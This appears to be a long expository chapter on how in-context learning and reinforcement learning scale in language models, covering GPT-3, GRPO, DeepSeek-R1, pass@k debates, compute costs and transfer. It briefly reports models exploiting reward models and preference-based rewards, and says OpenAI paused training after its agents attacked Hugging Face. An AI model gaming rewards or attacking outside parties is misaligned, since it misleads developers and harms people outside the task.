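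Nobody had designed GPT-3 to meta-learn, but the people who built it partly expected its abilities. Radford and colleagues had speculated a year earlier that a large enough model would infer tasks from text in order to predict that text, and Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 to test whether in-context learning would grow with size.

The third step combines two causes, network size and varied data, that the experiments only partly separate. Brown and colleagues trained all eight GPT-3 models on the same data, so the differences between the models show the effect of size, but they did not train a model of GPT-3's size on narrow data. Comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2 doesn't separate the two causes either, because OpenAI increased the amount and variety of text along with the size of the network.

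Comparing OpenAI Five with the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 gives a rough idea of how much the training data matter. OpenAI Five used nearly three times as much compute for its updates, but it learned a single game. The language model could answer general-knowledge questions, complete stories and unscramble some words, though it did none of these very well. The two systems differ in many ways, but compute alone clearly did not determine how broad their abilities became. The language model trained on text that millions of people wrote for their own purposes, while all of OpenAI Five's experience came from one game.

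Earlier results support part of the fourth step, because the bandit players, the robot hand and AdA all learned to learn by training on reward. GPT-3 adds evidence that the inner loop can cover a very wide range of tasks if the training data do. It doesn't show where an agent would get data that varied, or how reward could guide an agent through tasks it can't yet do at all. A language model learns from text in which somebody has already solved the task and written down the answer. Richard Sutton has since objected that language models learn from what people wrote and not from the results of their own actions.

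Brown and colleagues expected that scaling up prediction alone would probably hit limits. Their objective treats every token as equally important, and they noted that useful systems may need to take actions towards a goal and not just make predictions. They suggested learning the objective from people, adding images, or fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning would apply reinforcement learning to a network that prediction had already made capable, whereas OpenAI had started PPO on an untrained network for Dota and the robot hand.

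### Learning a task or finding one

The inference depends on GPT-3 really learning from its examples. In a 2020 LessWrong post, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubted that the results were so significant and described the system as essentially a bigger GPT-2. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell argued that solved examples often help a model locate a task it learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it anything. They showed that a better-worded prompt without examples could beat a prompt with examples.

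No one could learn French from ten sentence pairs, so GPT-3 must have learned it before seeing the prompt, and the pairs only show it that the task is to translate. GPT-2 must also have learned to summarize beforehand, because the prompt "TL;DR:" contains no example of a summary.

Brown and colleagues acknowledged this ambiguity and described a spectrum from recognizing a familiar task to learning an entirely new skill. They designed five word puzzles to test whether GPT-3 could learn new skills. In one, it had to recover a word with a random punctuation mark or space between each pair of adjacent letters. In others, it had to unscramble a word's letters or read a word spelled backwards. The table gives the percentage of words it recovered, with up to 100 examples in the few-shot setting.

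| Puzzle | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Unscramble, first and last two letters fixed | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Undo a rotation of the letters | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Unscramble, only first and last letters fixed | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Reverse the word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 learned these puzzles from the examples, because it could hardly do them without any and they were unlikely to occur in its training data. But the jump from 8 to 45 percent came from a single example, which can do little more than clarify the instruction. The slower gain from 45 to 67 percent looks more like learning. Some of the puzzle text also appeared in the training data. On the easier anagrams, GPT-3 solved 76 percent of the items with such overlap and 37 percent of the others, although only 7 percent of the items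 were affected.

GPT-3 fails to reverse the letters in a word even after 100 examples, which are enough to make this simple rule clear. Much of the difficulty probably arises because GPT-3 processes text in pieces that often cover several letters, so its input doesn't directly show the spelling. Still, the failure shows that GPT-3 is not a general learner, because a general learner could pick up such a rule from 100 examples.

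Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) later gave random labels to the examples in prompts for classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. Accuracy barely fell in any of 12 models, including GPT-3. The models were using the examples to learn what kind of text would appear and which answers were possible, not how texts correspond to labels. This supports the view that prompts locate tasks the models have already learned.

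Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) went further and reversed the labels, so that every positive review in the examples was marked negative. Small models mostly kept labeling reviews in the usual way. Large models followed the reversed labels, so they must have learned the rule from the prompt. On this evidence, learning from examples does improve with scale, as Brown and colleagues had claimed, although swapping two familiar labels is a very simple rule to learn.

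Google tested something closer to a new skill with Gemini 1.5 in 2024. The model was given a grammar of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, along with a word list and about 400 translated sentences. It then translated from English to Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues found in a 2025 paper that nearly all the improvement came from the translated sentences and almost none from the grammatical explanations, which a linguist could have learned from. Gemini could also draw on what it already knew about other languages.

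Both descriptions fit, depending on the task. The locating view matters for the scaling argument because it limits the breadth claim to tasks that resemble something in the training data, though the word puzzles and Kalamang show that the resemblance can be fairly loose.

### How a predictor learns from its input

GPT-3's results led researchers to ask why a network trained to predict text can learn from examples in its prompt. Their answers explain this ability at different levels.

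**Inferring a hidden concept.** Sang Michael Xie and colleagues (2021) proposed that in-context learning is implicit Bayesian inference. In their model, every document has a hidden concept, such as its subject and format, that influences all of its text. To predict the rest of a document well, a network has to infer the concept from the beginning. It treats a prompt with several solved examples as a document whose concept is the task, and infers the task from the examples.

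Suppose translation into French is the right concept for 1 document in 1,000, and each sentence pair is ten times as likely under that concept as under the alternatives. The odds in favor of translation are then about even after three pairs and 100 to 1 after five. This would explain why a few examples are often enough, and why random labels do little harm, since the rest of each example still points to the right concept. Xie and colleagues proved that such inference works under certain conditions even though prompts don't look much like ordinary documents. In this account, a model can only find concepts that its training made possible, just as the bandit player could only consider the two bandits it knew.

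Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) studied which properties of training data lead to in-context learning. They trained small Transformers on sequences of handwritten characters with labels. When every character appeared equally often and at random, the network stored the labels in its weights and did not learn from the context. It began to use the context when the data was more like language, with many rare characters and with characters appearing in bursts, as a person's name appears many times in one article and then not for months. The network has little chance to store a rare character's label in its weights, but if the character has just appeared, its label is in the context. Recurrent networks trained on the same data did not develop this ability.

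This matches the conditions for meta-learning in reward-trained networks, where memory is useful only if the answers vary. It also counts against the simplest reading of GPT-3, because whether a network of a given size and design learns from context can depend on its data.

Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found pairs of attention operations that they called induction heads. These look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. If "Mr Darcy" appeared earlier in the text, "Darcy" becomes more likely after the next "Mr". Induction heads form quite suddenly early in training, at about the time the model gets better at using its context.

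Other researchers showed that attention can carry out a learning algorithm. Suppose a prompt contains number pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a rule $y = wx$, and the network has to find $w$. Gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, starts with $w = 0$ and takes a step that reduces the squared errors. With step size $\eta$, the prediction for a new number $x$ after one step is

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

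With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, the new $w$ is $0.2 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) = 2$, so the prediction for 3 is 6, which is correct. Attention can compute this sum directly by comparing the query $x$ with each key $x_i$ and using the result to weight the values $y_i$. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues (2022) showed that a simplified attention layer can perform such a step, and that small Transformers trained on problems of this type came to behave in nearly the same way. Training, the outer loop, had produced an already known learning algorithm inside the network.

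It is less clear that large language models run gradient descent on their prompts. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning in a real language model with gradient descent on the same examples, and found that the two differed, for instance in how they responded to the order of the examples. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt switched off different attention heads in a range of language models and found that few-shot performance depends most, especially in larger models, on heads that compress the examples into a representation of the task. Many of these heads had begun as induction heads earlier in training. This fits the locating view better than the gradient descent view.

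**Fading with longer training.** Aaditya Singh and colleagues (2023) kept training small Transformers like those in Chan's experiments long after in-context learning had appeared. It faded, and the networks went back to relying on labels stored in their weights. Their prediction error kept falling, so a developer tracking only the error would have missed the change. Penalizing large weights helped preserve in-context learning.

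Work from 2025 helps explain this. Singh and colleagues found that the strategy that eventually replaces in-context learning still uses the context in part and shares some of its mechanisms with in-context learning, so the two compete but also help each other develop. They could make in-context learning last by matching the data more closely to what the two strategies have in common. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues described training as a trade-off between how well a strategy predicts and how complicated it is. A general rule is simple, while a table of memorized tasks is complicated but predicts the training tasks slightly better. Early in training, the rule's simplicity matters more. With enough training on the same tasks, the table's small advantage in prediction adds up until it outweighs its complexity.

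More tasks have the opposite effect, because the table becomes longer. Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) had already found this in networks trained on problems like the one above, but with several unknown numbers. The networks did well only on the tasks they had trained on until the number of training tasks passed a threshold, after which they solved new ones almost as well as the best general method. All these results come from small networks and artificial data, and language models train on text so varied that they can memorize only a little of it. But if the same holds for agents, using more compute on a fixed set of environments may train away the ability to learn, while using it on new environments may build that ability up.

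## What happened when reinforcement learning was scaled up on language models?

In 2020, Brown and colleagues suggested fine-tuning a language model with reinforcement learning, which required a source of reward. Early on, OpenAI trained a second network to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, and used its score as the reward for PPO. This made models much better at following instructions, but a model could learn to exploit the second network's errors. From 2024, developers also trained on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer is correct or code passes its tests. With such a check, a developer can keep training for as long as it has compute and problems, much as OpenAI had done in Dota.

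### The recipe

Developers start with a pretrained model and a large set of problems whose solutions a program can grade. The model writes many solutions to each problem, the program grades them, and a method like PPO makes the tokens in the correct solutions more likely. Each token is an action, and the model receives a reward only at the end of each solution.

PPO fits this setting awkwardly. Its value function has to predict, from a half-written solution, whether the final answer will be right, and developers usually need a second network about as large as the language model to do this. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no value function. It has the model answer the same question $G$ times and compares the answers with one another. If answer $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

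$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update then maximizes

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left[\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

The first part is PPO's clipped objective, where $\rho_i$ is again the ratio of new to old probabilities. The second part is a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference policy, usually an earlier version of the same model.

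If the model answers a question 16 times and gets it right 4 times, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a mistaken step in a solution that ends correctly also becomes more likely.

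If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. If all problems were equally hard, a model that solves 15.6 percent of them would get at least one right answer in 93 percent of its groups of 16, compared with only 1.6 percent for a model that solves one in a thousand. The method therefore depends on pretraining to provide the first successes.

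### o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, its first model of this kind, which wrote a long chain of reasoning before each answer. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to make this reasoning productive, but did not publish the algorithm. It reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, up from 12 percent for its earlier model GPT-4o. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reported in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* that o1 achieved its gains without much more training compute.

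Much of the improvement came from longer answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord concluded from OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning made the model somewhat better at any fixed length of reasoning, but helped much more by enabling it to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025, gave far more detail. It describes two models, of which R1-Zero matters most for the scaling argument. Developers had normally shown a pretrained model worked examples of good reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. It applied GRPO directly to its pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with a short template that called for reasoning before the answer. The reward depended only on whether the answer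 was correct and in the required format.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek used each batch of answers only once, as OpenAI had done with most of the data for OpenAI Five. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7 percent.

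The answers also grew longer throughout training, although the reward did not favour length. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The final score therefore reflects both more computation per answer and better use of it.

During training, R1-Zero increasingly checked its work, reconsidered earlier steps and tried other approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" and gave an example in which the model stops in the middle of an equation and starts again. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study, also describes this habit of reconsidering, which often begins with "wait" or "alternatively".

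This is strong evidence that a simple algorithm can greatly improve a skill without demonstrations of it, but weaker evidence of learning to learn. An RL² agent got a reward after each attempt and could use it in the next one, whereas R1-Zero got no outside feedback while it worked on a problem and could only check its own reasoning.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make R1, the version for general use, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, a reward for staying in one language and further rounds of training on human preferences. The language reward slightly lowered performance. In the final round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model exploited them when trained on them for longer.

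In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also set the clipping range $\epsilon$ to 10, far above PPO's usual 0.2. A token's probability could therefore rise to 11 times its old value before the clip had any effect. DeepSeek found that a smaller range cut off the updates for too many tokens and hurt performance, while a larger one could make training unstable.

### New ability or better use of the old?

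The base model had also learned from text in which people check their work and change their minds, so reinforcement learning might have made existing behaviors more frequent instead of creating new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

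Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time. Given 128 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. After training, it solves the first problem 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 10 to 45 percent, but even with 128 attempts it now solves only one of the two problems.

Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version at 128 attempts. Six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, produced similar results. Yue and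 colleagues concluded that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by" the base model. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's solutions could exceed its own base model's abilities.

Lucky guesses complicate the test, since every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard questions it answered correctly, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, and Xumeng Wen and colleagues later found that marking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change the comparison between base and trained models.

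The length of training may matter too. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, using 16,000 GPU-hours. They reported that it solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. They used several measures to keep the long run stable, including periodically resetting the reference policy.

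Later experiments found that reinforcement learning can either lower or raise a model's score when it gets many attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models from two families with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, as Yue and colleagues had found, the trained model scored higher than its base model with one attempt but lower with 1,024. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, training raised one model's score from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the direction of the change on a programming benchmark.

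Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods the models used on 240 questions, taking 16 answers to each question from each model. The trained model used fewer methods per question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. Yet 12.7 percent of its answers used a method that didn't appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of items directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, which is much faster. But a method that the base model uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44 percent of the time, so many of these methods may have been rare in the base model rather than new.

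Making a rare method more common is enough to explain both results. If a base model picks the right method once in 1,000 attempts, it has about a 64 percent chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the method five times as likely, that chance rises to 99 percent. If training makes the method ten times less likely, because other methods worked better on the training problems, the chance falls to 10 percent. Cheng and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified model in which a system selects a strategy and then carries it out.

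Chess allows a more controlled test, because a computer can check each move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained small Transformers on human games and gave them examples of written-out lines of play. They then trained the models with GRPO on puzzles, rewarding only completely correct solutions. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could bring out correct moves that had been nearly absent, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

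Repeated sharpening can greatly improve an ability that is nearly absent at first. If a solution needs three unusual steps and the model takes each one 1 percent of the time, it will find the whole solution about once in a million attempts. If easier problems first train it to take each step half the time, it will find the solution about once in eight attempts, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen the combination. None of these changes would count as a new ability on its own, but together they make a previously hopeless problem routine. Work by Yuan and colleagues in 2025, which Shen and colleagues cite, supports this picture by showing that reinforcement learning can combine skills from pretraining into new ones.

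The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as an ability. A base model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who can't check 1,000 answers. In these experiments, pretraining had largely determined where reinforcement learning would find its first successes, which is the important point for the scaling argument. Most of the tests also used small open models and much less training than the leading companies use, so they don't show how far a longer run could go.

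### Curves with a ceiling

For pretraining, developers had long been able to predict the result of a large run from small ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make this possible for reinforcement learning, using over 400,000 GPU-hours in total. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems, held back 1,000 more, and every 100 steps measured the share of its answers to these that were correct. They fitted the results with

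$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $C$ is the compute used, $R_0$ is the starting score, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. The model has made half of its eventual gain when $C$ reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 1$, for example, a run has made 91 percent of the gain at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 99 percent at a hundred times. The language-model scaling laws of 2020 describe an error that keeps shrinking as a power of compute, but fitting this curve assumes that reinforcement learning levels off.

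The fits predicted longer runs well. In the largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. They built the recipe for this run, ScaleRL, entirely from existing methods. Its fitted ceiling was 0.61, higher than those of the recipes published by DeepSeek and three other developers.

Some small details had a large effect on the ceiling. One group of GPUs generates the answers and another updates the model, and their programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio $\rho$. Computing the last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, although within the finished recipe it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Recipes that did well in short runs often fell behind in long ones. For example,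 small batches looked better early on, but scores on outside benchmarks then stopped improving, much as PPO stalls with too few parallel environments.

Khatri and colleagues found that training the same model with more compute eventually improved it very little, but that changing the setup could raise the limit on its performance. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed learning at first but led to a higher final score. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, beat the smaller model's best result using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This fits the chess results of Shen and colleagues, where the error after pretraining predicted how well a model would do after reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster.

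Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore compete for the same compute. Shen and colleagues tried 36 combinations of the two. When total compute was small, the best split gave nearly all of it to pretraining, because a weak model had too few successes to learn from. The best share for reinforcement learning grew with total compute, rising from 5 to 32 percent for their smallest model. They likewise found that longer pretraining went with faster learning in a language model trained on mathematical text.

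It is uncertain whether every task has a ceiling that researchers can estimate in advance. Meta reported that the training scores of its 2026 model Muse Spark kept rising by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning steps. Cheng and colleagues explain that a short stretch of an S-shaped curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it is hard to tell the two apart from early data. When they extended their runs to nearly twice the compute they had used for fitting the curves, the model trained only on mathematics followed the straight line more closely, while the one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues had mostly tested their predictions on problems from the same collection as the training data.

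### What another gain costs

Ord estimated how much more compute the leading models needed to improve by measuring the slopes in OpenAI's charts. In the o1 announcement, 100 times more reasoning per answer raised the AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent through training would take 10,000 times more compute. A chart for o3, o1's successor, was consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from 26 to 88 percent over about a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

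Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Estimates by Epoch AI and Andy Jones suggest that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more compute per answer. For the same gain, reinforcement learning compute must grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as compute per answer. Ord therefore concluded that matching the gain from one GPT generation would take about 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. He called this an educated guess, and it compounds the uncertainty in two rough rules.

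The early increases nonetheless added little to total training compute, because reinforcement learning had started with almost none. The table shows how a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute changes the total at different starting points, counting pretraining as 1.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Total after ten times more reinforcement learning | Increase in the total |
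|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Once the two are equal, the developer pays nearly the whole cost of each increase. In October 2025, Ord expected that developers could afford perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship that year. After that, he thought most gains would have to come from longer reasoning, which a company pays for every time someone uses the model. In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

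Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepted that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer answers, but disputed Ord's figures. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its o1 charts, so Ord had to infer slopes from a few unlabelled points. Better algorithms can also make the curve steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, for example, ScaleRL's score rose more than twice as fast as that of a GRPO recipe, though at much smaller scales than o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning while it was a tiny part of the company's budget.

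Epoch AI also doubted that longer answers would remain expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls 5- to 10-fold each year, although models that do well on benchmarks at low cost may be less reliable elsewhere.

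Ord's measure covers only one mathematics competition, the AIME. Epoch AI pointed out that developers have since put much of their effort into applying reinforcement learning to new fields. A run that made a model a much better programmer but left its AIME score unchanged would look like wasted compute on his chart. His estimate is therefore better evidence of the compute needed to improve one skill than of the compute needed for broad ability, which depends on transfer to kinds of task the model wasn't trained on.

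### How quickly the compute grew

When o1 appeared, reinforcement learning added perhaps 1 percent to the cost of training, by Ord's illustrative figures. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning run took 100,000 GPU-hours, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75 percent of the compute for pretraining its base model. OpenAI used about ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1. In July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as pretraining.

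Cursor, a company that makes programming software, went further in 2026. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (Digital Applied, 2026) reports Cursor's disclosure that its model Composer 1.5 used more compute after pretraining than its base model used during it. The article is marketing, and a small developer can reach this point more easily than a large one because its base model may have taken little compute to train. Still, the share rose from about one hundredth to parity or more in under two years.

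Some of the main results from this period came from spending on reinforcement learning rather than on a larger pretrained model. *RL environments and RL for science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, says that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so its gains over 18 months came from training after pretraining. If this is right, it is the best large-scale evidence for reinforcement learning, but the claim relies on outsiders' knowledge of runs that OpenAI has not fully described.

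OpenAI Five, the Dota agent, used about $6.7 \times 10^{22}$ operations for its policy updates. Epoch AI has estimated Grok 4's total training compute at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If half of that was reinforcement learning, as xAI's chart suggests, Grok 4's reinforcement learning used about 3,700 times as much compute as OpenAI Five's policy updates. The comparison is rough, and chips run further below their maximum speed in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because generating answers uses the hardware less efficiently. In its cost estimates for AI companies, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of their maximum speed during reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent during pretraining.

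Compute for reinforcement learning could grow so fast only because developers were moving it from other uses. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, written in 2025, predicted that tenfold increases every few months would bring reinforcement learning to the limit of total training compute, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which grows about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase would take about 20 months.

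Even that rate may not last. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that the top companies' compute had been growing faster than the world's supply of AI chips because they were taking a larger share of it. This could continue for a time, since others still held much of the world's AI compute. Within a few years, though, the companies' growth might depend on how many chips the world can make, and annual spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion. More money would then help only as fast as factories, power supplies and data centres could expand. Developers would also need enough environments to train in.

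Safety has also become a limit on scaling. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning of its newest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

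## Can language models trained by reinforcement learning learn unfamiliar tasks?

Even with unlimited chips, a developer could not build an environment for every job, so the bet of 2020 depends on models learning new tasks by themselves. A language model might do this in several ways, and it can manage one without the others. Training on mathematics might also make it better at law. It might start a new task badly and improve over an hour of trying, without any change to its weights. Or it might still remember a month later what it learned in that hour.

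### From mathematics to medicine

In *The problem with reasoners* (2024), the AI researcher Aidan McLaughlin argued that OpenAI had trained o1 on easily checked problems, hoping the gains would spread to other fields, and that the gains did not spread. He pointed to OpenAI's own comparisons, in which o1-preview did worse than GPT-4o at personal writing and no better at editing text, although it cost six times as much.

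Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, turned this into a general rule in a 2025 essay. He wrote that traditional software automates what people can specify, while neural networks automate what people can verify. A task suits reinforcement learning if the model can start over, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic score for each. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, adds that pretraining must also have covered the knowledge the field requires. Human reasoning, according to the paper, is not limited by domain knowledge.

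One reply to this argument is that McLaughlin's evidence came from the first model of its kind. Developers can also make softer tasks such as essay writing checkable by having one model grade another's work against requirements that experts wrote. That widens the range of trainable tasks, but a model can learn to score well without doing the task well, as R1 did with preference-based rewards. Some observers also see transfer in how successive versions of Claude got better at Pokémon, but this assumes that Anthropic did not train them on the game, which outsiders cannot check.

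Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, measured transfer in 18 open models that various developers had trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics or programming. They compared each model with its version from before this training, on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points on benchmarks from their own field and lost 3.2 on the others.

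These averages depend on a few extreme cases. Two versions of one model, Absolute Zero Reasoner, gained 30 and 25 points in their own field. Without them, the average change there would be −0.2. Eight of the 18 models got worse even at the kind of task they had trained on, so part of the pattern may come from the uneven quality of open models in early 2025.

A controlled experiment by Hu and colleagues is better evidence. They used GRPO to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on questions that depend on subject knowledge. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 across the other fields. It improved at programming but got worse on the knowledge benchmarks, and the programming copy also got worse on them. The gap between the trained field and the rest widened during training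 and then levelled off. A different starting model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere after mathematics training, so training in one field does not always lower scores in the others.

These results don't fit the verifiability argument well. A program can check the answers to the medical benchmarks, but training on mathematics did not help with them. The copy trained on knowledge questions got worse at knowledge benchmarks but improved at mathematics. This is probably because longer and more careful reasoning helps a model calculate but does not give it medical facts it never learned. If so, small models should show less transfer than larger ones, which have more knowledge to reason with. However, Hu and colleagues found that the gap between trained and untrained fields grew with model size, though their largest model had only 32 billion parameters.

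Transfer can also fail within a single field. Ai2, a research institute, built a mathematics benchmark called OMEGA from 40 problem templates. Some test problems are harder versions of familiar ones, such as a question about a dodecagon after training on octagons. Others combine skills that the model learned separately, and others require an unfamiliar approach. Reinforcement learning helped considerably with the harder versions, much less with the combinations and hardly at all with problems that required a new approach.

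One response is to train on more varied tasks. *Reasoning Gym* (2025) is a library of over 100 kinds of task, including algebra, logic and geometry, each with a program that generates unlimited problems and another that checks the answers. It applies the idea behind Procgen's game levels to reasoning. A position paper, *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, instead argues that the problem is pretraining, because a model trained only on text learns to reason in ways tied to particular wordings. It proposes that developers separate reasoning from knowledge by training on reward earlier. A model trained this way would still need some initial correct answers to reinforce, which R1-Zero could produce because it started from a pretrained model.

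### Training across repeated attempts

A model that lacks a skill might acquire it by trial and error during use. This requires exploration, and in 2024 Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that language models mostly explored poorly even in simple bandit problems, unless they had substantial help such as a summary of the results so far. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides little incentive to explore better because it treats each attempt as separate. An agent that fails but discovers something useful for its next try gets no reward for the discovery.

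Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the RL² idea from 2016 to a language model. In their method, LaMer, a trial consists of up to three attempts at the same task, and it ends as soon as one succeeds. After each failure the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to try next. Both the record of the attempt and the reflection go into its input for the next attempt, while the weights stay fixed. An action in attempt $n$ gets credit for later attempts too. For actions at the start of an attempt, this is

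$$G^{(n)} = g^{(n)} + \gamma\, g^{(n+1)} + \gamma^2 g^{(n+2)} + \dots$$

where $g^{(n)}$ is the return within attempt $n$ and $\gamma$ is a discount between attempts, normally 0.6. The reflection earns reward as well, according to how the next attempt goes.

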